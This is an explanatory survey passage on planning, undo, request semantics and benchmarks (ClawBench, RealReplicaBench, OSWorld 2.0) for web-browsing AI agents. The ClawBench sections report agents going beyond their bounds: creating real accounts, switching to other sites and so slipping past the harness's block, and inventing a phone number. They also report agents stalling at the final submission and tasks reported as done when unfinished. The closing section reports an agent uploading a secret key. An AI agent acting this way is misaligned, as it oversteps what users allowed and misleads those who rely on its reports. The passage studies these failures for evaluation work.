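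A fixed plan resembles the first descent of a depth-first search, except that it has no earlier branch points to return to. *BEAP-Agent* (2026) describes an agent that searches depth-first. When it runs out of untried actions on a page, it returns to the nearest earlier page that still has some. In *TreeFlex* (2026), the model chooses which saved state to resume from, so one agent can search in any of the three orders.

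Shahnovsky and Dror knew of no web agent that strictly planned everything in advance, so they built one. They compared it with WebArena's step-by-step agent on all 812 of the benchmark's tasks, using GPT-4o-mini for both. They also completed 794 of the tasks by hand to compare their own routes with the agents'.

| Measure | Step by step | Planned in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 38.41% | 36.29% |
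| Steps in the human route that the agent also took | 82% | 58% |
| Actions carried out as the agent intended | 82% | 90% |
| Departures from the human route that the agent recovered from | 36% | 31% |
| Average number of steps | 15.0 | 20.2 |

The human routes averaged 7.9 steps. The gap in completed tasks is about 17 out of 812, which could easily be chance. The difference in routes is much larger. In one task, the agent had to find how long it takes to walk from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to Harvard and then drive to the airport. Its plan left out switching the map to walking directions. A person looking at the page would notice that another mode of travel was selected.

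The harness put both the plan and the current page in the planning agent's prompt at every step, so the agent could depart from the plan. The experiment therefore tests the effect of adding a written plan to a step-by-step agent. It doesn't show how well an agent would do if it followed a plan without looking at the page.

The success rates are also doubtful. In the paper's breakdown by website, neither agent exceeds 13% on any site, and those rates can't average to 38%. Zhang and colleagues got a success rate of only 16.5% from WebArena's agent with GPT-4-Turbo.

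### Why tree search needs an undo

When a browsing agent abandons a route, it has to return the website to an earlier state, which is harder than taking back a move in a chess program's search. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) explains that earlier agents did this by going back to the starting point and repeating every action up to the page they wanted. That works in a sandbox but not in a live shop, where the browser's "back" button may restore the old page without changing the basket on the server. If the agent then repeats "Add to basket", it ends up with two of the same item.

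WebOperator is a tree-search agent designed for this problem. It separates temporary state, such as an open menu or the scroll position, from persistent state, such as cookies and the site's stored data. An action that changes persistent state counts as destructive, even if it only adds something. The agent handles these actions as follows:

1. Before a click, simple rules predict whether it is destructive. Links count as safe, and so do buttons with labels such as "back" or "search". Other buttons and the Enter key count as risky, and the agent postpones them while it explores.
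2. After the action, the harness looks at the requests the browser sent. It treats GET requests as harmless, and POST and similar requests as signs that something changed.
3. If the action was destructive, the harness discards all earlier pages and starts a new tree from the current one.
4. To return to a page in the current tree, the harness opens the nearest address that reliably reloads the same page. It does this in a separate tab and repeats any remaining steps there, comparing each page with a saved copy. If one doesn't match, it gives up and leaves the main tab alone.

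With GPT-4o, WebOperator completed 54.6% of the WebArena tasks, but its safeguards depend on sites following conventions. A link that unsubscribes the user with one click passes the first two checks, since it is a link and sends a GET request. The second check also runs only after the server has acted. The separate tab protects only the page in the main tab, because both tabs are logged in to the same account.

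An agent can search fairly freely while it reads and compares pages, but it can't try out a purchase to see whether it's a good idea.

### Predicting a page instead of opening it

An agent could avoid having to undo an action by predicting its effects first. Researchers call a model that makes such predictions a world model, and it can be an ordinary language model with suitable instructions. In WebDreamer, the model gets a screenshot and a proposed action and describes how the page would change, such as which elements would appear or disappear. The agent can score the predicted pages as if it had visited them, then carry out only the most promising action. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) reproduces WebDreamer's instructions and adapts them to a whole computer screen.

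*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of such methods, distinguishes this use from a more limited one, in which the world model checks an action that the agent has already proposed. For the fridge order, it might predict that a button labelled "Continue" will place the order immediately. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) describes this as a main advantage of the approach, since a prediction that takes little compute can prevent a harmful or irreversible action.

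However, a model can only predict from what it knows. It may predict the layout of a delivery page correctly but get the delivery date wrong, because the date depends on the shop's stock. Errors also grow when the model predicts from its own predictions, as *The Horizon Gap* (2026) notes. If each prediction has an 85% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance of getting five in a row right is about 44% (0.85⁵).

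Some of the errors may also fall on the most important steps. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) reports results from ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation. A world model that kept learning alongside the agent predicted 84% to 86% of observations exactly, but only 73% to 75% of the steps that ended a run. A version that stopped learning got worse as the agent's behaviour changed, with exact predictions falling from 81% to 68%. Ending a simulation isn't the same as placing an order, but these results show that a model can be accurate on average and still miss about a quarter of the most important events.

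Prediction may also be unnecessary when the agent has good instructions. The agents tested in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* had tutorials, which may already contain much of what a world model would predict.

### Subgoals, checks and replanning

Many agents plan on two levels. A planner writes a few subgoals, and an executor works out the clicks for each when it reaches the page. SuperBrowser's planner and worker divide the job in roughly this way. This division helps because a subgoal such as "choose the single purchase" still applies whether the page offers a button, a menu or a checkbox.

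In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao use this structure to test each part separately. Their agent works like this:

1. The planner writes a list of subgoals, *g*₁ to *gₙ*.
2. The executor takes actions towards the current subgoal.
3. A judge model reads the page and the record of actions, and decides whether the subgoal's intended effect has occurred. This is a postcondition check.
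4. If it has, the executor moves on. If the subgoal still fails after several attempts, the planner revises the plan.

The planner can revise the plan locally, by keeping the completed subgoals and writing new ones for the rest of the task, or globally, by starting again with a different approach.

One example shows why the postcondition check is separate from the action. The task was to find deals for Great Escape, a Six Flags amusement park. The executor searched Google and clicked a result for Six Flags Great Adventure, a different park. The harness recorded a success because the link had opened. The agent then found a menu of parks but failed three times to select Great Escape. The postcondition check correctly reported that the agent had never selected the park.

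Aghzal, Stein and Yao gave the agent 104 tasks on live websites, mainly with the small model GPT-5-nano. They compared plans in ordinary prose with plans in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a formal notation that researchers have used since the 1990s. In PDDL, each type of action has preconditions, which must be true before it, and effects, which are true after it. An invented example for the park task would be:

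```
(:action select_park
  :parameters (?p - park)
  :precondition (on-homepage)
  :effect (park-selected ?p))
```

In the PDDL plans, 84.6% of the steps matched a step in a human-written plan, compared with 70.6% in the prose plans. The PDDL plans were also shorter than the prose plans, with an average of 4.4 subgoals compared with 5.5. The human plans averaged 3.0. The prose plans often included clicks on menus and filters that the model had only assumed to exist.

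The benefit probably comes from the concise format, since no planning program checked the logic. The model wrote the plan first and then the preconditions, with instructions to make them consistent with the plan. Preconditions written this way can't expose a missing step, but they give the judge model a clearer statement of what each subgoal should achieve.

Better plans helped, but even with human-written plans the agent completed only 36.4% of the tasks, because it often failed to carry out the steps. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 29.2% and 17.3%.

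One round of replanning substantially raised the shares of subgoals and tasks completed, although the new plans were no closer to the human ones. The match stayed at 84.6% for PDDL and fell to 65.0% for prose, and the share of human steps missing from the PDDL plans rose from 2.2% to 14.5%. Some steps were missing because the planner had instructions to leave out finished steps when it continued an old plan. More importantly, the agent had now seen the site and could plan around what was there. But some of the improvement may come from the extra attempts that replanning gave the agent.

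The process depends on the judge being right. When Aghzal, Stein and Yao reviewed 50 postcondition checks by hand, they agreed with 41. If the judge wrongly passes a subgoal, the agent moves on without having completed it. If the judge wrongly fails one, the agent may repeat a step that worked, which is a serious problem if that step was placing an order.

### Switching between a full plan and the next step

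Since full plans work best on predictable sites, an agent might decide during the task how far ahead to plan. In Zhang and colleagues' WebUncertainty, a model rates from 0 to 1, before each planning step, how unfamiliar the page is and how hard the remaining work looks. At 0.4 or below, the planner breaks the whole remaining task into subgoals and commits to the first. Above 0.4, it chooses only the next subgoal.

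They tested the parts of the system with Qwen-Max, a model from January 2025:

| Planning method | WebArena, 812 tasks | Live websites, 129 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Always plan the whole task | 39.2% | 56.6% |
| Always plan only the next subgoal | 38.2% | 58.1% |
| Switch between them | 40.1% | 63.6% |

As one would expect, full plans did slightly better in the sandbox, and single subgoals did slightly better on live sites, where pages are less predictable. But the difference on live sites was only two tasks. Switching gained seven more tasks, though the gain would probably be smaller on new ones, because the 0.4 threshold was the best of six values the team tried on those same live tasks.

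WebUncertainty also uses tree search to choose the clicks within each subgoal, and tries to tell two kinds of doubt apart. The model may not know what to do, or it may know several good options. For each page, it proposes *K* actions and gives each a confidence from 0 to 1. With *E* as the average confidence and *H* as a measure of how evenly the confidence is spread (1 if all actions are equal), the system calculates

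lack of knowledge = 1 − *E*

ambiguity = *H* × *E*

If two buttons both get 0.9, the lack of knowledge is 0.1 and the ambiguity is 0.9. If clicking one turns out badly, the search tries the other. If both buttons get 0.2, the lack of knowledge is 0.8, and the search is more likely to leave the page and try a different route.

If the model is sure that one button is right (0.9) and the other is wrong (0.1), the average is 0.5. Oddly, the formula then scores its lack of knowledge five times as high as when it can't choose between two good buttons. The method still seems to help, since success fell by 9.3 percentage points on the live tasks and 3.4 on WebArena without it.

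Because it searches, WebUncertainty is slower than a plain step-by-step agent, averaging 351 seconds per live task compared with 205. WebPilot, an earlier tree-search system, averaged 804.

### Whether agents follow their own plans

An agent can write a sensible plan and then do something else. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, measured how often this happens. They had three open models write a plan, then put it in the prompt of an ordinary step-by-step agent. A program checked whether the agent carried out all the steps in order, allowing other actions in between.

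On WebArena, agents kept to the plan in 42% to 68% of runs, depending on the model. The range was 28% to 45% on Mind2Web and 12% to 27% on two benchmarks for household and coding tasks. Agents were much less likely to keep to longer plans. On WebArena, agents using Qwen3.6-35B kept to 59% of plans with four or five steps and 5% of plans with more than ten.

These figures are approximate. On a sample of 100 household runs, the program agreed only modestly with two human reviewers, who agreed no better with each other. An agent can also be right to depart from its plan, for instance when the filter is sold out. It becomes a problem when the agent skips a safeguard, such as checking the delivery date, and nobody notices because the order goes through.

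Oota and colleagues then built harnesses that enforce different kinds of plan. The table shows success rates on 204 WebArena tasks.

| How the agent works | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action at a time, no plan | 45.5% | 33.2% | 31.8% |
| One action at a time, plan in the prompt | 47.2% | 33.8% | 30.4% |
| Fixed plan, no replanning | 37.2% | 36.4% | 29.0% |
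| Plan revised after each step | 38.9% | 31.5% | 36.4% |
| Subgoals assigned to separate workers | 53.7% | 39.5% | 37.8% |
| Several plans, each carried out in full | 58.0% | 57.7% | 30.6% |

Putting a plan in the prompt made almost no difference, much as in Shahnovsky and Dror's experiment. Enforcing a fixed plan lowered success for two of the three models. Assigning subgoals to separate workers helped all three models, so the benefit seems to come from organising the work around the plan.

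The last row needs more caution because the agent carried out several complete plans and a judge model picked the best result, giving it several chances at each task. Oota and colleagues also gave the ordinary agent three attempts and the same judge, and report that the multi-plan agent still led by 15 to 23 points on WebArena. That is hard to reconcile with Gemma's results, where several plans did no better than a single ordinary run. The method would also be unusable for purchases on a live shop, because three full attempts at ordering a filter could produce three orders.

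When the models could pick the type of plan for each task, their choices were no better than if they had assigned the same mix of plan types at random. On the household tasks, a judge model's rating of a plan was also only weakly correlated with the agent's success (never above 0.18), so a user who finds a plan sensible has learned little about whether the agent will succeed.

### Planning by models that reason at length

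Most of these experiments used small or older models. The leading models of late 2026 can reason at length before they act, and that reasoning often includes a plan. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes planning as a part of reasoning from a separate written plan that the harness keeps in the model's context. A capable agent needs to plan as part of its reasoning, but it is less clear whether a separate written plan still adds anything.

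No direct test of this on websites with the newest models seems to be available yet. The closest one is a robotics study, *Embo-Harness* (Wu, Liao and colleagues, 2026), in which GPT-6 Astra controlled a simulated robot arm in 20 tasks, three times each. The model succeeded in 65.0% of the runs when it planned as it went, and in 61.7% when an extra call first divided the task into subtasks. That is a difference of only two runs out of 60, so the separate plan neither clearly helped nor clearly hurt success, but it increased the time taken from 13.9 to 16.5 minutes.

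*Show-Harness* (2026), another robotics study, found that frontier models failed mostly at grasping and placing objects rather than at planning, and that more reasoning mainly removed unnecessary steps. A robot arm requires precise movements that a browser doesn't, so planning could matter more on websites.

*SHarP* (2026), whose subject is closer to browsing, reports that switching off one agent's initial planning step made no detectable difference on 50 shopping tasks. However, the agent attempted each task only once, so the experiment could have detected only a fairly large effect.

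Some evidence also favours planning first. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) used 50 puzzles and logistics problems with exact rules, such as stacking blocks or moving parcels. GPT-4o solved 77.5% of the solvable problems when it wrote a complete plan in advance, and 40.0% when it acted step by step. But the written descriptions contained everything the model needed, which is rarely true of a website. A single impossible action also ended a step-by-step agent's run, and across all the models, these agents checked the current state before only 7% of their actions. The tests deliberately excluded models with built-in reasoning, which the paper notes may behave differently.

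In the same experiment, a method that had the model itself search through possible plans used about 22 times as many tokens as a direct answer and did no better. When the rules are known, a conventional search algorithm may be a better use of computation. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) describes an agent that builds a formal model of its software tools, including what each one requires and changes, and then uses such an algorithm to plan. It outperformed agents that wrote their own plans, as well as an ordinary agent with the same computing budget. Search was especially useful when one action could undo the result of another. In those cases, it scored 8.9 points higher than a simpler planner that ignored such conflicts.

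A browsing agent could use this method only on sites that specify what their actions do. Even WebMCP tools have no formal list of preconditions and effects. For now, the agent has to infer these from the page, and a wrong inference can make its plan wrong.

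## Actions that change something outside the browser

A state-changing action alters something a website stores, such as an order, a message or a setting. Reading only fetches existing information. In the fridge example, the agent was reading when it searched the old orders. It changed the shop's records when it put the filter in the basket. After it pressed "Place order", the shop charged a card and sent a parcel.

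The distinction between reading a page and changing something outside the browser isn't exact. Servers usually log every visit, and a click on an advert can cost the advertiser money. But the visitor didn't ask for either effect, and the technical standard for web requests classifies requests by what the visitor asked for.

### Safe and repeatable requests

Browsers and servers exchange requests under a set of rules called HTTP. Fielding (2022), in *HTTP Semantics*, sets out the current standard, RFC 9110, which classifies requests by two properties. A request is safe if the sender asks only to read something. It is idempotent if sending it several times should have the same effect as sending it once. Let *f*(*s*) be the state of a website after it receives the request in state *s*. Leaving aside logs and other effects the sender didn't ask for, a safe request satisfies

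*f*(*s*) = *s*

and an idempotent request satisfies

*f*(*f*(*s*)) = *f*(*s*)

| Request | Typical use | Safe | Idempotent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GET | Fetch a page | Yes | Yes |
| PUT | Replace a stored item with a new version | No | Yes |
| DELETE | Remove an item | No | Yes |
| POST | Submit a form or post a message | No | No |

Because of the second property, a browser can resend a PUT request without harm if the connection fails before the server's reply arrives. It shouldn't automatically resend a POST request unless it can determine that repeating the request is harmless or that the first one never took effect. The standard also advises browsers to distinguish safe from unsafe requests when presenting actions to users, so that users know a request is unsafe before the browser sends it.

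These categories describe what a request should do, but some site owners ignore them. In Fielding's example, a web address ends in "page?do=delete", so opening the link deletes something. The standard requires owners to prevent this, because programs that follow every link on a site would otherwise delete pages. A one-click "unsubscribe" link has the same flaw.

Many POST requests change nothing the user cares about. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded 177,687 requests of the unsafe types while agents worked on live websites, excluding final submissions. Advertising and tracking accounted for 57.1% of them, and bot checks and database queries for another 41.5%. Only 0.2% updated a basket or similar session data. A harness that treats every POST as a sign of change, as WebOperator does after a click, could therefore get mostly false alarms on such sites.

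Sites often use POST for searches because it can carry more data than a web address. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026) defines a safe request type for such searches. If sites adopt it, distinguishing a long search from an order will be easier for a harness.

Pages can also send requests without a click. http.dev's *HTTP Methods* notes that Google's crawlers send PUT and DELETE requests because of scripts on the pages they load. Some forms use similar scripts to save each entry as it is typed, so an agent can give a site the user's phone number before deciding whether to submit the form.

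When an agent repeats a click, the browser may not send the same request. Suppose the agent deletes the top message in a list, sees no change because the page is slow, and clicks the same spot again. If the list has moved up, the agent deletes the next message too, even though DELETE is idempotent. A second click on an order button may send a second POST request and place the order twice. *Method Semantics* explains that some services prevent this with an idempotency key, a unique code that lets the server recognise a repeated request. An agent usually can't tell whether a shop does this, so it should check the order history before clicking again.

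### How far an action can be undone

Neither property shows whether the user can reverse an action. Deleting a photo is idempotent and may be permanent. Posting a comment isn't idempotent, but the user may be able to remove it a second later. A separate scale is needed for this:

| Can the user undo it? | What it takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Freely | One more action on the site | Turning a display setting back off |
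| At a cost | Money, time or a lost opportunity | Posting back a filter that doesn't fit |
| Only with another party's help | Somebody else's agreement | Cancelling an order after the shop's deadline |
| Never | Nothing would be enough | Sending a friend the plans for their own surprise party |

An item in a basket usually belongs in the first row, but a ticket site may hold a seat for several minutes once it is in the basket, which stops other people from buying it. Undoing a change also requires knowing what was there before. The agent that moved the cookbook out of the fridge owner's basket can put it back only if the agent's history still includes the cookbook.

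The same problem affects saved settings. *A Functionality-Grounded Benchmark for Evaluating Web Agents in E-commerce Domains* (Zhang, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) lists deleting a saved address among the unintended changes an agent can make to a shopping account, along with buying the wrong item and misconfiguring automatic top-ups. It criticises earlier shopping benchmarks for ignoring these changes. A user can easily re-enter their own address, but may have no other copy of a relative's.

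An agent can cancel a refundable hotel booking for free until the cancellation deadline, but cancelling after that costs money. Even before the deadline, cancelling doesn't undo the agent's other actions. If the agent cancelled an older booking to make this one, cancelling the new booking won't bring back the old room or its price.

Some email services let the sender cancel a message for a few seconds after pressing "Send". After that, undoing its effects depends on the recipient. A second message can easily correct a wrong meeting time, but withdrawing a resignation may require the employer's agreement. The agent presses the same button in both cases, so it can't judge the risk from the button alone.

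A disclosed home address belongs in the last row. The recipient can promise to delete it, but the user can't check for copies, and an address is much harder to change than a leaked password. If the form saves entries as the agent types, this irreversible disclosure happens before the agent submits the form, when the user and the harness may not expect it.

### How ClawBench blocks the final submission

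Researchers who want to test orders and applications on live sites have to prevent the agent from completing them. ClawBench does this for 153 everyday tasks on 144 websites, such as ordering food, applying for jobs and booking appointments. The agent acts for an invented user, Alex Green, and has that user's personal details, résumé and email account, along with a fake credit card. Each task works as follows:

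1. A person does the task by hand, and the team identifies the request that would complete it, including its address, type and required fields.
2. The agent attempts the task on the live site, with a limit of 30 minutes. Its other requests go through normally.
3. If the browser sends a request that matches the final one, the harness copies its payload (the data it carries) and blocks it before it reaches the server.
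4. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, compares the payload and the record of the run with the request and the human run, then passes or fails the agent.

In the human runs, the harness blocked the final requests and no ordinary navigation.

The project description reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *ClawBench* gives the example of ordering one Pad Thai on Uber Eats with the note "no peanuts". To pass, the agent has to reach the last checkout step with exactly one Pad Thai, the user's home address and the note. An agent that omits the note fails, even if it presses the right button.

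The design works only if a single request completes the task. Zhang and colleagues therefore left out tasks with several irreversible steps in a row, account changes they couldn't contain, real payments with no safe point to block, and sites that require a phone code or identity check. *REAL* (2025) avoids this limit by using replicas of 11 websites, where the action can go through and a program compares the stored data before and after. One of its tasks is to book a stay in London and then message the landlord about it. If the booking were blocked on a live site, the agent would have no booking to message the landlord about.

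ClawBench protects only against the request the team identified. Agents could create real accounts with a disposable email address, and some switched to a different website when they got stuck. In one run, a rental application on Zillow became a contact message on another site, and the harness had no pattern that matched it.

### ClawBench results

Zhang and colleagues tested eight models from late 2025 and early 2026 in the same harness, once per task:

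| Model | Tasks passed | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | $7.51 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.1% | $1.02 |
| GLM-5 | 24.2% | $0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.0% | $1.55 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% | $1.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.8% | $3.34 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | $1.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.3% | $0.11 |

There were 68 tasks that no model solved and none that all eight models solved. People took a median of about four and a half minutes per task, and Sonnet took about ten.

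Among the runs that got started, failed ones used more actions than successful ones. Sonnet's median was 120 tool calls in failed runs and 64 in successful ones, while Gemini 3 Flash's medians were 74 and 45. Harder tasks probably need more steps, but many agents also repeated actions that couldn't work. While creating a meeting poll, Gemini 3 Flash received the same error in 125 of 163 turns. GPT-5.4, by contrast, often stopped almost immediately, with a median of four tool calls per run.

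The pass rates include runs that didn't end in a correct submission. They add up to 215 passes, but the harness intercepted a final request in only 111 of the 1,224 runs, so at least 104 runs passed without one. The rules allow this in some cases, such as when a site requires a phone number the agent doesn't have and every earlier step was correct. For the Pad Thai order, the project deliberately uses a placeholder that no request can match, so the judge must decide from the rest of the record.

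The scores are more trustworthy for Sonnet than for GPT-5.4. A human reviewer agreed with the judge on 93.46% of Sonnet's runs and 84.97% of GPT-5.4's. The GPT-5.4 figure overstates the judge's reliability, because the two never agreed on a pass. The judge passed 10 runs, the reviewer passed 13, and they disagreed on all 23. For Sonnet, they agreed on 47 passes.

The judge could also miss errors in the payload. It passed a run on the Make-A-Wish site in which Sonnet had invented a phone number. In a DoorDash task, it criticised Sonnet for ordering a 20-piece box of McNuggets, although that was the quantity requested. That run would have failed anyway because the checkout request lacked a basket number, though Sonnet had concluded that both items were correct.

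### Newer ClawBench scores

A second version of the benchmark has 130 tasks on 63 platforms and separates two checks that the first version combined. According to TIGER-Lab's *ClawBench*, a program first checks whether the agent sent the right kind of final request. A judge model then checks whether the data in that request matches what the user asked for, so a wrong delivery address counts as a failure. The lenient judge accepts the data unless it contradicts the user's instructions, and the strict judge also rejects unclear cases.

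The scores that Ecosyste.ms reproduces from late May 2026 correspond to these numbers of tasks:

| Model | Final request sent | Correct, lenient judge | Correct, strict judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71 | 58 | 32 |
| GPT-5.5 | 59 | 46 | 24 |
| GLM-5.1 | 63 | 45 | 23 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 57 | 44 | 16 |

Opus passed 44.6% of the tasks with the lenient judge and 24.6% with the strict one. The gap may be partly because a checkout request can refer to a basket by number without listing its contents, so the judge can't confirm the order. The tasks and harness differ from those in the first version, so the rise from 33.3% to 44.6% doesn't measure progress. Several generations of models have come out since May and may do considerably better.

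Even with the lenient judge, 18% to 29% of the final requests from these four models didn't match what the user had asked for, and nothing would have blocked those requests on an ordinary site.

### RealReplicaBench

A team at Alibaba.com released RealReplicaBench in August 2026 to test agents on e-commerce work in simulated systems. The technology blogger 数字生命卡兹克 writes in *说一个反常识的真相，Agent如今在真实工作场景的成功率依然很低* that the team selected the 107 tasks from about 200,000 workflows of its agent product, Accio Work. In one task, the agent has to find the cheapest shipping route from Dongguan to Dallas that takes no more than 30 days, then book the sea freight.

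Another task concerns a purchasing manager, Dana, who returns from a few days away to about 300 emails. The agent has to:

- work out the current requirements for a laptop stand from ten messages, some of which change earlier ones;
- choose the cheapest qualified supplier out of 20, including some with confusingly similar names;
- label the winning quote and flag three suspicious emails that ask for payment to a new account;
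- save a draft reply, schedule a meeting and write a summary in a fixed format.

A program then inspects the mailbox, drafts, calendar and summary with 42 checks in 23 groups. The agent gets a point only if all 23 groups pass. This is strict, since an agent with an independent 98% chance of passing each group would complete the task only about 63% of the time. But with partial credit, an agent that missed a fraud attempt could score the same as one that wrote a slightly untidy summary.

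In an open harness called Pi, Claude Opus 5 came first, having passed 65 tasks (60.75%), and Qwen 3.8 Max and DeepSeek V4 Pro tied for third with 49.53%. The choice of harness mattered a good deal, since two models passed more than half the tasks in Pi and six did in Alibaba's own harness. The models had ready-made tools for email, calendars and shops, so the results don't directly show how well they would do by clicking through web pages.

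In September, Alibaba.com's president, Kuo Zhang (2026), described a benchmark called CommerceAgentBench in *AI agents can talk, but can they actually do the work?* The top score was 66 out of 107 tasks (61.7%). It appears to be the same benchmark under another name. Agents often failed to find payment fraud in long email threads or to settle disputes with conflicting documents, and no model led in every category. Alibaba sells an agent for this kind of work, so it has an interest in showing that general models struggle with it.

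### Stopping before the final submission

In ClawBench, six of the eight models had many failed runs that stopped at the last confirmation, which Zhang and colleagues call hesitation. In a sample of 26 failed runs by Sonnet, seven stopped before the final submission, and bot checks blocked eight.

The paper's main example of hesitation may actually show a harness error. Sonnet had put a cleanser and a serum in a basket and was typing the delivery address when the run ended in the middle of a word. The shop's checkout software had just sent a preliminary request with several fields still empty, and the harness had misclassified it as the final one. An interception normally ends a run, so the harness probably cut the agent off before it reached the last button.

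ClawBench reasonably counts it as a failure when an agent actually stops at the button, because the instructions give the agent "full authorization" and tell it not to ask for confirmation. A user who delegates a dinner order on those terms goes without dinner if the agent doesn't place it. Stopping also isn't caution if the agent ran out of time or left without telling the user what remained to be done.

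General permission to order food doesn't cover every order the agent might prepare, because the user gave it before anyone knew what would be in the basket. If the agent has had to invent a phone number, it should stop and explain what is missing, as ClawBench's instructions also require. A benchmark that rewards submitting the order regardless could encourage developers to build agents that submit doubtful orders. Many products already require approval before the agent submits an order.

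The earlier rule for asking questions gives a rough idea of when stopping is worthwhile. With the lenient judge, 13 of Opus 4.7's 71 final requests were wrong, or about 18%. Suppose the user would catch any error when shown the order, and that checking it costs them the equivalent of $1. The agent should then submit without asking only if

0.18 × *L* < $1

which means a mistake has to cost less than about $5.50. This may be true of a basket the user can cancel freely, but not of a nonrefundable flight. Better models will raise the threshold, and so will agents that can tell which of their orders are doubtful. Users who approve orders without reading them lower the value of asking.

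A fair score would therefore report several outcomes separately:

| How the run ends | What it means for the user |
|---|---|
| Correct submission | The task is done. |
| Wrong submission | The user has to undo it, if that is possible. |
| Correct order ready, and the agent asks for approval | The user needs a few seconds to finish. |
| Unfinished, with an honest report | The user knows what remains to be done. |
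| Unfinished, but reported as done | The user may discover the problem too late. |

Researchers could weight wrong submissions by how hard they are to undo. They should also count unwanted changes the agent makes along the way, such as deleting an address. This is much easier on replica sites, where researchers can compare the stored data before and after the task.

The test also needs tasks in which the agent should stop, as in the paired tasks by Liu and colleagues. RealReplicaBench already has one limited example, in which Dana's agent has to save its reply to the supplier as a draft. An agent that sends the reply has done more than the task allows.

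## How errors build up and go unnoticed

An agent that rarely makes a mistake on any one step can still fail most long tasks, because a single wrong date or address may spoil the result. If the agent doesn't notice the mistake, it may report the task as done.

### A simple model

Suppose a task has *n* steps, every step has to be right, and the agent gets each one right with probability *p*. If errors on different steps are independent, the chance of completing the task is

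P(success) = *p*ⁿ

With *p* at 0.99, an agent completes about 74% of 30-step tasks (0.99³⁰) but only about 4% of 318-step tasks (0.99³¹⁸).

The agent can do better by catching its own mistakes. Let *r* be the share of errors that it notices and repairs. A step then ruins the task only if the agent gets it wrong and fails to repair it, so the failure rate per step falls from 1 − *p* to (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*), and

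P(success) = [1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)]ⁿ

With *p* still at 0.99, the results are:

| Steps | No errors repaired | Half repaired | 90% repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 30 | 74% | 86% | 97% |
| 100 | 37% | 61% | 90% |
| 318 | 4% | 20% | 73% |

On long tasks, recovering from errors can matter as much as accuracy. But some errors, such as sending a message to the wrong person, can't be undone. If one error in ten is irreversible and the agent repairs 90% of the others, its chance of completing 318 steps falls from 73% to about 55%.

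The model's other assumptions are also unrealistic. Errors tend to come in groups, because an agent that misreads the request at the start will probably make several related mistakes. In an extreme case, an agent that gets 99% of its steps right could make all its mistakes in 1% of its runs. It would then complete 99% of its tasks, however long they were. Steps also differ in importance, since an unnecessary scroll only wastes a second, while entering the wrong delivery address can mean losing the parcel.

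Using the average task length in the formula can also give a misleading success rate. If half of an agent's tasks take 30 steps and half take 606, the average is 318 steps, which gives a success rate of 4%. Calculating the rate for each length separately shows that the agent completes about 37% of its tasks, nearly all of them short. The formula explains why length matters, but it can't predict how often a particular agent will succeed.

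### Long workflows in OSWorld 2.0

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, tests agents on 108 long computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim or applying for a visa document. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the first OSWorld. Agents use desktop programs and the lab's own copies of 31 web services, including email, banking and team chat. In some tasks, new messages arrive while the agent works, or the agent must ask a simulated user for missing information. Tasks average about 27 checkpoints, which the lab applies to the final state of the files and websites. An agent completes a task in full only if every checkpoint passes.

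At the benchmark's release in June 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and earned 54.8% of the available credit. The same model scored 83.5% on the original OSWorld.

Claude Opus 4.7 completed 13.9% of the tasks when it made tool calls one at a time, averaging 318 calls per task. In the simple model, this corresponds to getting 99.4% of calls right. An agent with that accuracy would complete about 83% of 30-step tasks. Leading agents scored close to that on the first OSWorld, where runs averaged about 30 steps. The match is probably partly coincidence, because the newer tasks differ in much more than length.

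The partial scores show that the errors aren't independent. If Opus 4.8 had an independent 54.8% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints, it would almost never pass all of them. It passed every checkpoint in about one task in five, so its successes must have been concentrated in certain tasks.

Longer tasks were harder. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, and no model in the lab's comparison completed a task that takes people more than 163 minutes. But agents also did badly on 44.4% of the tasks that take people less than half an hour, often because these required quick reactions or close visual checking. GPT-5.5 scored about the same with a limit of 150, 300 or 500 steps.

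The XLANG team read the records of the runs and found that the agents could usually click and write code well enough. Most failures came from problems such as these:

- **Hidden information.** For an expense claim, the agent needs employee details that appear only in an old report, and has to match receipts to bank charges. Opus 4.7 collected much of the evidence, but lost exact daily allowances and attachment details before it submitted the claim.
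- **Changes during the task.** In a purchasing task, one of the rules changes through a chat message while the agent is busy with something else. The budget and the permitted suppliers then change as well. Agents often kept working from the old rules.
- **Unasked questions.** Weaker agents submitted an incomplete visa application when they should have asked the user for the missing financial evidence.
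- **Timing.** On a hotel site, a pop-up moves continuously. The agent clicks where the close button was in the last screenshot, but the button has already moved.

The team also found cases where an agent saw evidence against an early decision but never revised it. Recovery and repair made up less than 7% of each model's activity. These agents failed most of the tasks, so the low share probably doesn't mean that there was little to repair.

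An agent can pass every checkpoint for the requested result and still cause damage that doesn't appear in the task's score. In separate safety checks, one agent uploaded a software project that contained a secret access key. Another downloaded 372 megabytes of audio, which used almost all of the 398 megabytes left on the disk.

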